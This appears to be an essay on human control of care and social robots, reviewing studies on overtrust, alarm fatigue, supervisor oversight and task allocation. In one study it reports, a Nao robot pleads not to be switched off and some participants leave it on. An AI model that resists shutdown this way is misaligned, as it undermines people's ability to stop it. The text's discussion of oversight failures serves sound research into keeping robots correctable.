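Methnani and colleagues claim that variable autonomy ensures meaningful human control, because designers must state who is responsible for what before any handover can work. This is a good reason to write the responsibilities down, but the claim is too strong. A designer can name the person who takes over and still be wrong about whether that person will respond or notice the error. Their worked example is also credit card lending software, not a robot, and they didn't test it.

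### Control through design

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a robot that would search a burning building and sort decisions itself. It would make routine decisions alone and pass its operator the morally sensitive ones, such as whether to protect firefighters at the cost of victims' lives. The operator could also take back a decision that the robot had wrongly kept. The researchers put six deliberately provocative statements about measuring control to five experts in one online discussion of about 90 minutes.

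Several of the experts said that people can control a robot through its design. One argued that control is still meaningful if the operator or the designer can influence the situation in the right way. This fits Joan's case, where the nurse who marked the urgent medicines may control the robot better than anybody watching it. But a manufacturer could abuse the idea by claiming that every robot is under human control because a human designed it. Tracing counters that claim by requiring the designer to understand what the robot is likely to do in a home like Joan's, and to accept that others may hold him or her to account for it.

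The experts treated control as a matter of degree. They agreed that an operator who misses a decision because he is overloaded lacks meaningful control, and one warned against judging control by results, since a person in control can still make a mistake. Two thought missed interventions mattered much more than unnecessary ones. This may be right in a fire, but unnecessary interventions do more harm in Joan's flat, because each one means somebody is checking on or overruling an adult who was entitled to refuse. If her son rings after every refusal, she will have less say than before, even though he will miss nothing.

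Verhagen and colleagues also report the objection that tracking doesn't help decide who is responsible, so tracing alone should settle that question. Even if this is correct, tracking is worth keeping for care robots, because a robot that ignores Joan's reasons serves her badly no matter how clear it is who is at fault.

One discussion among five people can help refine an idea but can't show that it works. All five had published on meaningful human control, so they were unlikely to reject it. The researchers had not yet tested their design with operators.

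### Is preventing harm enough?

These conditions mostly concern avoiding harm and knowing who is accountable for it. In the handbook chapter *Out of control*, Peeters objects that this approach neglects how people may flourish with such machines. Peeters argues that people develop moral character partly through the surroundings in which they act, including the machines they use, and wants care robots that support reciprocity and empathy.

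In Joan's case, all six conditions could hold, yet a year later her son might ring only when the robot alerts him, and talk only about tablets. A safety review would find nothing wrong. A better-designed robot might suggest that he ring on an evening when she has taken all her tablets, or help her send him a photograph, so that she gives something as well as receiving care.

The objection to tracking is weaker than it seems, because tracking covers any relevant human reason, and a son's wish to have a proper conversation with his mother is surely relevant. Peeters's argument does count against applying the conditions only to accidents. Flourishing is also much harder to check than a missed dose, so a company could easily claim to promote it with little evidence.

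### Who is the human in human control?

Writers on health care often don't say what makes human control of AI real or who should hold it. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed 42 papers and guidelines that use the term. They counted 25 mentions of clinicians as the people in control, five of patients and four of designers. Designers were mentioned more often, 19 times, as people who make control possible for others. Each point the reviewers looked for was missing from most of the 168 passages they analysed.

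Much of that literature concerns surgery, diagnosis and triage, where a clinician is usually nearby, but Joan may be the only person in her home. At least six people or organisations have some claim to control her robot, and they differ in what they can see and change.

| Possible controller | What they can see | What they can change | Where interests may clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | Her own reasons, feelings and wishes, though she may forget events | Whether she accepts help; simple settings | She may want to take risks or keep things from her carers |
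| Family | Her history and habits; alerts and visits | Reminders, permissions and who receives alerts | Worry, workload, money and disagreements among relatives |
| Professional carer | Her condition and treatment; what happens during visits | The care plan and advice on medicines | Workload, professional duties and fear of being watched |
| Deployer, such as a care home | Records from many residents; staffing | Which robot to use, house rules and access to data | Costs, liability and managing staff |
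| Remote operator | The robot's camera view at that moment | The robot's movements during a session | The employer's targets and the resident's privacy |
| Manufacturer | The software and data from many homes | Features, updates and whether the service continues | Sales, subscriptions and demand for training data |

No one in the table can both see everything that matters and change it. For example, the manufacturer can alter the software in every home overnight but doesn't know why Joan refused the tablet, and Joan, who does know, can't alter the software.

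Sharing out decisions therefore makes more sense than appointing one controller. Joan should decide ordinary matters, such as when the robot stays quiet and which rooms it enters. A nurse or doctor should decide which medicines are urgent, and Joan and her family should choose whom the robot alerts. In a care home, the deployer has to make sure the person it alerts is on duty. The manufacturer has to explain what the robot can't detect and provide a stop command that works.

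### Robots that report on people

Dividing up decisions is hardest when people disagree about what information a robot may pass on to others. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, put invented cases to 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The 123 participants were older people (aged 62 to 95), relatives and friends who cared for someone, and paid carers.

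In one case Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved more. She resists the robot's encouragement and isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves. The groups of older people were the most open to letting the robot pass information to professionals, which surprised the researchers because it was older people's privacy that was at stake. One older participant saw no point in having the robot if it didn't pass information on, but others called this kind of monitoring unethical or "Big Brotherish". A paid carer suggested a gentler method, in which Marie and the nurse look at the robot's printout together. This seems better than a secret report because Marie gets a chance to explain.

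Louis, 75, plays online poker through his robot and doesn't let it tell his family when he falls. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, so his daughters-in-law had to provide more care. The family wants to reprogram the robot to report falls and block the poker. Paid carers usually thought the gambling was Louis's business as long as he had mental capacity, and some suspected the family of protecting an inheritance. Some older participants were more sympathetic to the family, who might have to deal with his debts.

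Participants also disagreed with how the family divided authority. Many thought professionals should make medical decisions, and some wanted Louis's sons to decide other matters instead of his daughters-in-law, even though the women did much of the caring. A robot with a single family password can't settle a dispute like this, because it gives control to whoever has the password.

Paid carers noticed that the robot could watch them as well, and one worried that somebody could program it to "turn against me". Recording carers might expose neglect, but Jenkins and Draper point out that it could also make an older person lose trust in a good carer.

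They conclude that carers' interests sometimes outweigh those of the older person, and that a robot's safety role should come before its role as a companion. Their most useful proposal is that everyone agree the terms of use in advance and revisit any decisions about information. Putting safety first is more debatable for a robot whose main purpose is company because, as they recognise, a user may get less out of it if she can't trust it to keep things from her care team.

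Jenkins and Draper also see a problem with adjustable settings, which suit a wider range of users but can be taken over by a domineering relative. One safeguard would be to let a relative add a reminder on their own, but require Joan's agreement before the robot shares anything new about her, or an independent person's agreement if she can't give hers.

The study shows how people reason about such conflicts, but it can't show how they would behave. Many participants came from the project's existing user panels, and they were judging stories about other people's robots.

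### Trust in the deployer

A robot's user may worry more about whoever deployed it than about the robot itself. *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on trust in robots has paid too little attention to the deployer. It compares three attempts to run the same experiment, in which people guide a robot arm to pull bolts out of narrow tubes.

Researchers planned an experiment with the same robot and task at a university, a manufacturing firm and an aerospace company. The university volunteers raised few concerns. Workers at the manufacturing firm feared that managers would use poor results to choose whom to make redundant. They took part after the researchers had involved them in design workshops and promised to give the firm only combined results. At the aerospace company, management and the union were already in dispute over automation, and the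 experiment never started.

Cameron and colleagues asked 11 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, to build Lego models of robots giving care. Some participants imagined a robot that would keep secrets and wouldn't judge. When the researchers asked them to reverse their stories, these participants realised that a manager might get hold of all the information the robot held.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because the workplaces differed in many ways, the volunteers were far younger than most care home residents, and Cameron and colleagues have not formally tested their model. But the deployer often decides who can read a robot's records. If a resident asks the robot to keep a secret, it should tell her, before she confides in it, whether the care home's policy allows that.

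### When capacity changes

Agreeing terms in advance is hardest for people with dementia, who may have the most to gain from it. Joan may be able to follow a discussion of her medicines in the morning but not in the evening. She may be able to decide whether to go for a walk but not to weigh the risk of missing a dose. A single setting that marks her as capable or incapable would be wrong for part of most days.

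It would be better to match the level of protection to the decision. If Joan refuses a walk or an exercise video, the robot should accept this at any hour without assessing her state of mind. For the few refusals that could be dangerous, it should follow what she agreed to on a good day and bring in a person.

This can create a conflict between what Joan wants now and what she wanted earlier. Suppose that in March she agrees to let the robot tell her nurse whenever she refuses an urgent medicine, and in October she begs it not to. Tracking doesn't settle the matter, because both wishes are hers. There is a fair case for following the March agreement, since the robot would tell only the nurse, who can talk to Joan and may still respect her refusal. An agreement that allowed the robot to punish her would be much harder to defend. Jenkins and Draper describe a case close to this, in which the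 robot refuses to cooperate with Nina, who has recovered from a stroke, when she is rude.

Parents can set limits on a child's robot that nobody should impose on a competent adult, such as bedtimes or forbidden topics. But a ten-year-old who tells a robot about bullying has some claim to privacy, and the parent who receives the reports may be the person the child is afraid of. The robot should explain from the start, in words the child understands, what it will pass on. It could keep routine conversations private and report signs of serious danger to a suitable adult, who won't always be the account holder. Because children usually become more able to make their own decisions as they get older, their parents' access should shrink over time.

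### Remote operators and privacy

A remote operator needs a good view of the home to steer the robot well, which reduces the resident's privacy. NEO's booked sessions and signal lights protect an owner who understands them. Joan might not know what the lights mean, and her visitors and care aides may never have agreed to appear on camera. If her son holds the account, he could presumably use his phone to let a stranger operate the robot in her bedroom.

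The operator may also be a poor overseer. He has causal power over the robot's arms but little knowledge of the household. He can see Joan push away a cup of tea, but he doesn't know that she does this every afternoon and drinks it later. His job may also give him mixed motives. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, such as when a hiring manager must also check the hiring software for unfairness. An operator who is supposed to protect Joan while collecting training data for his employer has a similar conflict.

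Designers can reduce this loss of privacy by showing people only what they need for the task. An operator fetching a parcel from the hall doesn't need to see the bedroom, and a nurse dealing with a refused tablet may need only the tablet's name and what Joan said. Access should end when the task does, and the family should be able to check who looked and why. Wherever possible, permission should come from the people on camera, not just from the person who pays for the robot.

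### When the maker stops

Families may not notice how much control a robot's manufacturer has until the company stops supporting it. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a small talking robot for children that depended on the company's servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding deal fell through, and that the robots would stop working. Parents could switch Moxie off but had no way to keep it running, and some had to explain the shutdown to children who had grown fond of it. Embodied later offered a way for owners with technical skills to run the robot from their own computers.

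Closer supervision by parents wouldn't have helped. The maker has to prepare while it still has money and staff, by making some of the robot's functions work offline, arranging for others to run its software, and promising enough notice for people to find a replacement or say goodbye. It should also decide in advance what will happen to recordings of the people who lived with the robot.

For Joan, a shutdown could be dangerous as well as upsetting. If the server fails at seven, she gets no reminder at eight, and her son gets no alert because the failed server would have sent it. He needs a separate service that warns him when the robot stops responding.

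## Do people in charge of robots notice and correct their errors?

A separate alarm can alert Joan's son when her robot stops responding. But if the robot keeps running with the wrong medicine time in its schedule, everything on his phone looks normal, so he has to suspect a mistake before he can correct it. In several experiments, people went along with a robot they had reason to doubt. In another, a supervisor kept blocking a robot that was right.

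### Following a robot that may be wrong

*Overtrust* means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants. The best-known demonstration is a staged fire that Robinette and colleagues ran at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2016. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how they asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it went to the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice. Once each volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Outside the door, the robot was now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

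*We need to discuss what jobs robots should do* (Rajendran, 2023) reports that all 26 participants followed the robot, though half had seen it navigate badly. The other 16 volunteers presumably took part in the variations that Georgia Tech describes. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still followed its directions. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself.

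The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the result may not apply to a quiet evening at home. It's also debatable how unreasonable the volunteers were, since a robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting could still have the right information about fire exits. Nobody had put the volunteers in charge of the robot, so their position was closer to Joan's than to her son's. But Wagner, one of the researchers, still maintained eight years later in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to overtrust robots.

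In a newer experiment closer to home care, *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online one of four videos in which a household health robot announces that it is four o'clock and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers that the medicine is due at five. Participants were asked what they would do in the user's place. 113 said they would take the medicine at four, 53 said five, and ten gave a different answer.

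In two of the videos, the robot explained the discrepancy by citing a change made on an iPad through the family's shared account. This explanation raised the share of people who blamed somebody else's edit from under 5% to 35%, and lowered the share who blamed the user's own error from half to 22%. But it made little difference to what they would do. Among those who chose one of the two times, 52 of 83 followed the robot when it gave the explanation and 61 of 83 when it didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

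Wang and colleagues call this a tendency toward overtrust, but the video doesn't show which time was right. An electronic schedule is often a better record than memory, so following it could be sensible. It is more worrying that some participants followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference. In real life they could have checked the label on the packet. They were also deciding for a fictional person. Someone sure of her own memory might resist the robot more, and someone with dementia less.

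### Switching a robot off

If Joan's son notices that something is wrong, he may need somebody in the flat to stop the robot. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether people would hesitate to switch a robot off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot called out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

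Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea waited ten seconds on average, about twice as long as the others.

The experimenter had only offered to let participants switch the robot off, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. Some left it on because they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would act if they had a good reason to switch a robot off. Horstmann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers urged people to give a robot electric shocks, and every participant went up to the maximum. A care home could probably overcome most of this reluctance by giving staff a firm rule about when to switch a robot off.

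According to the methods section, 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help from the experimenter, who had shown them the button earlier in the session. A short press produces a status report, and only a long press shuts the robot down. If so many students had trouble after a recent demonstration, a care aide who last saw the button months ago may well do worse.

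### Getting people to listen

Designers can easily leave out pleas like Nao's, but a care robot still needs some social skills, because people have to listen to it. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions*, practical guidance for social care, explains that many assistive robots are meant to help people do things for themselves, so the robot tells the user that the oven is on instead of turning it off. The warning is useless if the user ignores it. Menon calls how well a robot keeps to the social norms of its surroundings, such as how often it interrupts and how close it comes, its *social credibility*. If it loses credibility, the user may ignore its prompts or switch it off. Menon cites research in which people were more willing to switch off a robot they saw as a mere device than one they saw as intelligent and social.

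Designers therefore face a conflict, because the qualities that persuade Joan to check the oven could also make her less likely to doubt the robot when it gives her the wrong medicine time. Horstmann and colleagues' results suggest that designers can partly avoid this conflict. Whether participants met a chatty Nao that told jokes or a businesslike one made no significant difference to whether they switched it off, but the robot's plea did. However, the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect of friendliness, and people who had met the chatty robot liked it better and felt more stress afterwards.

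Menon proposes that when the robot's credibility falls below a *disengagement threshold*, it should drop, delay or quieten any prompt that isn't critical to safety, so that the user still responds to the ones that are. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which prompts are minor. Menon's examples of prompts to leave out include offers of food or drink, but for a woman prone to dehydration, the offer of a drink may be the most important prompt of the day. A robot that goes quiet because Joan is annoyed has also changed her care, so it should notify her nurse.

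### Why supervisors stop paying attention

Too many messages can also wear out the overseer, a problem called *alarm fatigue*. Suppose the robot sends Joan's son five alerts a day, and one alert a month needs him to act. He opens about 149 others for nothing and soon learns that ignoring an alert is nearly always safe. Raising the threshold for an alert would spare him most of them, but it would also make the robot more likely to leave out the one that matters.

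Having no alerts at all causes a different problem, because people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. If the robot gives Joan two medicine reminders a day and one in 500 is wrong, her son would have to check 730 reminders a year to find one or two mistakes. If engineers make the robot ten times more reliable, mistakes will be almost seven years apart on average. Joan will be safer, but her son will have even less reason to stay alert and will be more likely to miss a mistake.

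People who supervise robots usually have other work too. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants count medicines while robots deliver others to patients' rooms. For each delivery, a participant can let the robot go alone, with a 75% chance of success, or stop counting and steer it. A busy care worker faces much the same choice, and may let the robot carry on because she has no time to step in, whatever she thinks of its reliability.

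Supervisors can also lose practice. A nurse who gives out tablets every day will probably notice an odd dose. If a robot takes over the routine rounds and passes her only the unusual cases, she has to make the hardest decisions when she is most out of practice. Doing some of the rounds herself would help, though it would take up part of the time the robot was supposed to save.

Saunderson (2021), in *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators — and social influencers*, observes that people also tend to defer to social robots as they would to another person. Saunderson recounts a 1990s Stanford experiment in which people evaluated a computer they had worked with. They were far more critical when they typed their answers on a different computer across the room. A care home that collects feedback through the robot's screen may therefore receive too few complaints. Having a person ask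 for feedback, with the robot out of the room, would work better.

### Supervising a robot tutor

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues recorded what one supervisor did over 25 sessions in two English primary schools. A Nao robot helped children aged eight to ten with a touchscreen game about food webs. The children had to keep ten animals alive by moving each one to something it could eat. The robot could encourage the child, repeat a rule or move an animal towards its food. It had 655 possible actions, counting every variation.

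The supervisor, a psychology PhD student, controlled the robot from a tablet. At first the robot acted only when she chose an action. The software learned from each choice and soon began to propose actions, which she could approve, cancel or replace. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the proposal after a short delay. In one round, she accepted a proposal after 17 seconds and replaced another about four seconds later. At 44 seconds she had the robot move the mouse closer to some wheat. The child tried other animals first, then fed the wheat to the mouse.

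Treating silence as approval saves work, but a supervisor who looks away then approves everything. *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism* (2024) describes a system that requires explicit approval instead. A language model writes a question for an autistic child, and the robot asks it only after an expert presses "yes". The expert also judges whether the child answered correctly. If the expert is distracted, the robot waits. Waiting is the better default for a lesson, where a pause does little harm, but it could be worse for an urgent medicine, because the reminder might never come.

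In the study by Senft and colleagues, the numbers of proposals the supervisor accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 children. The researchers had expected her to accept more proposals and make fewer corrections as the robot learned. She said the work became easier, though, and she could eventually type notes on a laptop while keeping an eye on the tablet at the start of a session.

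Her diary helps explain the figures. In the third session she was cancelling every suggestion to keep out inappropriate ones. By the thirteenth she had noticed that the robot was "often suggesting good things" and that she was skipping them automatically. Late in the study she still tended to block valid proposals. The researchers' main explanation is that the robot made proposals too often for her to consider each one properly.

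She trusted her robot too little, while the volunteers in the staged fire probably trusted theirs too much. This may be partly because she had watched her robot start from nothing and was responsible for the child in front of it, whereas the volunteers met a robot labelled as a guide. Because she blocked so many good proposals, the number she rejected doesn't show how many of the robot's errors she caught.

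*Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (Senft, 2018) tested whether supervision helped children by comparing three groups of 25. One group had the supervised robot, another had a robot acting alone on what it had learned from the supervisor, and the third had a robot that gave instructions and then stayed passive. Children with either of the active robots found more correct pairs of animal and food than those with the passive robot, and their game measures were 10 to 30% better.

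But the children didn't learn measurably more. The average gain was 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the autonomous one and 0.12 with the passive one, where 1 means gaining every mark still available. Once the robot had been trained, live supervision made no clear difference to the average child. It may still have been worthwhile, because stopping a single upsetting remark would hardly change an average over 25 children. The study had only one supervisor, who later became a co-author. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a robot choosing actions at random might have done as well as the one the supervisor trained.

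### Robot-assisted therapy for autism

DREAM, a European research project, used supervised autonomy with younger children who have autism. Cameras followed the child's gaze, movements and expression, and software estimated how engaged the child was. The robot then took the next step in a script written by therapists, or paused the script to win back the child's attention. A therapist could see each proposed action in advance and replace it. Therapists had good reason to check, since the project's software for recognising facial expressions was right only about 64% of the time in realistic conditions.

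*Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) reports that most robot therapies supporting neurodivergent children's mental health still rely on teleoperation, which it describes as too costly and time-consuming to sustain.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results of DREAM's two randomised trials. In the first, 69 children, aged four on average, had 12 clinic sessions practising imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). Children who worked with the robot did as well as those who had conventional therapy, and they were more engaged. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler set-up designed for schools and homes. Outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

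Neither trial had a group without therapy, as the researchers cautioned in The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). The trials therefore can't show how much the children would have improved anyway. Equal results also don't mean less work for staff. The Star reports that a human mediator joined the robot sessions in the clinic, and Byford, in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, notes that a therapist supervised the robot. In *DREAM Lite*, on a simplified version of the system, Mazel and Matu (2021) claim only that supervised autonomy "could decrease the burden" on clinicians.

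The trials also compared the robot and its supervisor, as a team, with a human therapist. The results support using supervised robots in this kind of therapy, but they don't show how many of the robot's errors the supervisors caught.

### How many robots can one person oversee?

A robot that needs its own supervisor saves little labour. Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle *fan-out*. They estimate it from *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long the person needs to deal with it when it does need attention.

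fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs unattended for 18 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of attention, its supervisor has time for nine others while it runs. She can therefore handle at most ten robots, a fan-out of ten. An operator steers a NEO in Expert Mode throughout, so it has no neglect time and its fan-out is one.

A supervisor could handle all ten robots only if their calls never overlapped, and even then she would have no free time, but in practice calls do overlap. If each robot needs attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others, then when one of the ten calls, there is a 61% chance that at least one other needs attention. With five robots, the chance is 34%.

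Calls for help from robots in the same care home are unlikely to be independent. If ten residents are due their tablets at eight and all ten robots call for help, the last resident waits 18 minutes. Staggering the reminders would shorten that wait, but it wouldn't help if a faulty update reached every robot at once.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor knows when a robot needs her. A robot with the wrong medicine time in its schedule won't call her, so someone has to look for the error. If she needs an extra minute per check to work out what has been happening in the flat, interaction time rises from two minutes to three, and the maximum number of robots she can supervise falls from ten to seven.

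### Oversight as a formality

A care home could ignore this limit and put one night nurse in charge of 20 robots. On paper, every robot would still have a human overseer. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems. People often can't do what the rules expect of them, but their presence is reassuring, so an organisation may keep using a system it should repair or abandon.

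The nurse is also at risk. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and blaming the nearest human similarly protects the system's reputation. If a resident falls and the nurse misses the alert, the records will show that she received it and had a stop button. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

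Oversight can still be useful despite these criticisms. The DREAM therapists could block an unsuitable action before a child saw it, and removing the night nurse would leave 20 robots with nobody to catch their mistakes. Green's criticism is strongest against a deployer that relies on oversight without checking that it works. A deployer can start by listing the conditions an overseer needs, but it can also measure how well she does her job.

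### Testing an overseer

One way to test whether a supervisor notices a robot's errors is to plant harmless faults. With the agreement of residents and staff, a care home could occasionally show her a wrong time for a vitamin tablet, without telling her when. Her *detection rate* is the share of these faults that she notices. The home should also record her false alarms, because a supervisor who cancels everything, as Senft and colleagues' supervisor did early on, will catch every fault but also block every useful action.

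*Time to intervene* should be measured from the moment the fault begins, not from when the person in charge of the robot opens the alert. It must be shorter than the time harm takes to occur, so 20 minutes may be fine for a late vitamin but far too long for chest pain. The *quality of the correction* depends on whether she fixes the cause. If she only silences a mistimed medication reminder, the wrong time will still be in the schedule tomorrow. *Recovery* means the resident gets the right dose and the robot returns to the right schedule. The home should record how long this takes.

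A supervisor can do fairly well on each measure and still leave many faults uncorrected. If she notices 90% of them, reaches 80% of those in time and corrects 80% of those properly, she fixes only 58% of the total.

Small tests can mislead because their results are imprecise. If a nurse catches 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The home should also repeat the test after several months, since anyone is likely to be alert in the first week. Where it is safe, the home should compare the results with those of a robot running alone, as Senft and colleagues did, to find out whether the overseer prevents any harm.

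The results would also make it easier to assign blame fairly. If several trained nurses with a normal workload miss the same fault, the home should change the alert or the staffing rather than discipline the next nurse who misses it.

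## How can tasks be divided between people and machines?

*Function allocation* means deciding which parts of a task go to a person and which to a machine. An obvious method is to give each part to whichever does it better. If several trained nurses miss the same fault, the care home may have given them a job that people do badly, and it has to decide again who does what.

### Fitts's list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) contains the best-known comparison of what people and machines do well. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues for a US government board planning the future of air traffic control. They judged that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples to general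 rules, and using judgment. Machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

The list gives a sensible first answer in Joan's flat. The robot keeps track of the eight o'clock tablet every evening, and a nurse judges whether a refused tablet matters. The list is also easy to understand, and it roughly describes what engineers have automated since 1951, which is mostly routine work.

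It works less well as a rule for designing a particular service, because it compares people in general with the machines of 1951. Fitts and colleagues cautioned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and software that learns from examples now does some of the pattern recognition and inductive reasoning they credited to people. Joan may no longer have the long-term memory they credited to people. Choosing the best performer for each step can also make the whole job worse. If the robot measures a drink, an aide carries it and a nurse records it, somebody could make a mistake at each handover.

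Fitts and colleagues knew that the list wasn't a complete method. In the same chapter they discussed cost, training and the loss of skills that people rarely use. They thought people's tasks should be active and interesting. They also suggested that machines should monitor people rather than the reverse, because people are poor at monitoring machines. For example, equipment could stop an air traffic controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. A pill dispenser that releases only one dose a day follows the same principle. Fitts later called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

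### Complementary, not comparable

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's work in terms that suit machines, such as speed, force and error rate. But once engineers can describe a job that exactly, they can in principle build a machine that does it better, so the comparison tends to leave no person in the system. Jordan argued that people and machines complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

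Jordan's principle suits care better than a contest between people and machines does. A robot can offer Joan a drink every hour without getting bored, and her son can work out that "I'm not thirsty" means she is worried about reaching the toilet in time. But a care agency can't use the principle to decide whether the robot or the aide should bring the glass. Jordan's description of machines is also dated. Robots that use language models can improvise, and small changes of wording can alter their decisions, so they may have the inconsistency that Jordan found in people.

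The economic theory of *comparative advantage* explains why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Burkhard, Seufert and Guggemos use it to divide work between people and machines in *Relative Strengths of Teachers and Smart Machines*. In their example, a teacher needs 10 minutes to coach a student and 5 to give feedback on homework, while a machine needs 15 minutes for either. In the time each needs for one coaching session, the teacher could give feedback twice, but the machine only once. The machine should therefore do the coaching, because it gives up less feedback by doing so.

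Suppose a teacher has four students to coach and eight pieces of homework to give feedback on. Alone, she would need 80 minutes. If a machine coaches while she gives feedback, they finish in 60 minutes, and she works for only 40 of them. If she coaches and the machine gives feedback, the machine takes 120 minutes to get through the homework.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the machine the more personal job only because the teacher is so quick at the other one. Burkhard and colleagues assume that lower quality shows up as a longer task time, but in care it often won't. A 15-minute chat with a robot may be worth less to Joan than five minutes with an aide. Whether some parts of care should stay with people regardless of the arithmetic is a separate, moral question. The calculation also leaves out supervision. If the teacher spent ten minutes checking each coaching session, she would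 save no time.

### Testing the list with a robot arm

*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Fitts's approach holds when a person and a robot handle the same tool. At Delft University of Technology, 26 healthy adults aged 22 to 42 used a rotary tool on the end of a robot arm with handlebars to remove simulated damage from a surface. The task resembled smoothing a damaged aircraft fan blade. The surface was clear plastic over a screen that showed the damage as black rectangles.

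The job had two parts, steering the tool over the damage (position) and pressing down (force). Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, called overblending. Participants tried all four ways of dividing the two parts between person and robot, five times each. When the robot did both, it strayed off the damage at points the researchers had chosen, and the participant had to press a button to stop it.

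Mol and colleagues followed Fitts in expecting better results when the person steered and the robot pressed than the other way round. The table gives average ratings for usefulness and medians for everything else.

| Who steers / who presses | Time (seconds) | Overblending (points) | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Frustration (0 to 100) | Participant's own autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person / person | 110 | 0 | 0.18 | 24 | 20.5 |
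| Person / robot | 113 | 21 | 1.04 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Robot / person | 109 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot / robot | 91 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 10 | 4.5 |

The expected division, in which the person steered and the robot pressed, caused less overblending than its opposite. Its median error was equivalent to less than one fully damaged pixel (100 points), compared with about 124 when they swapped roles. The time taken did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people lost time by steering inefficiently, while the robot lost as much going back over places where the person had pressed badly.

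Neither way of sharing the work improved on people working alone, in time or in overblending. The supervised robot was the fastest, as its designers intended. Mol and colleagues write that it also had the least overblending, but its median overblending was well above the medians for both arrangements in which the person steered, and those differences weren't statistically significant.

Participants' preferences agreed with Fitts more clearly than their performance did. They found it more useful and satisfying to steer while the robot pressed than to press while the robot steered or to work alone, probably because it was less tiring. The researchers point out that less strain can prevent injuries even if the work gets no faster.

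The experiment is a narrow test of Fitts's list. The robot followed a prepared path over the damage, so it apparently didn't have to find the damage by looking, and the experiment hardly tested people's advantage in perception. The arrangement in which the robot steered might also have done better if the robot had moved differently.

The autonomy ratings may matter more for care. They fell by only two points when the robot took over the pressing, but by 14 when it took over the steering. This suggests that people can hand over effort and still feel in charge, as long as they decide where the tool goes. A robot arm could perhaps carry the weight of Joan's cup while she guides it to her mouth. However, none of the 26 participants was old or frail, only four were women, and the autonomy questionnaire was new and not fully validated.

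### The jobs left over

Participants rated supervising the robot second for usefulness and satisfaction, even though it gave them the least autonomy. But they supervised it for less than eight minutes in total, over five runs of about 91 seconds each, so their ratings may not apply to an aide who supervises robots all day.

*Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article about industrial control rooms, describes how designers automate because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Nobody designed these leftover tasks as a job. The operator must also check a system that its owners installed because it was supposed to do the work better than she could. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

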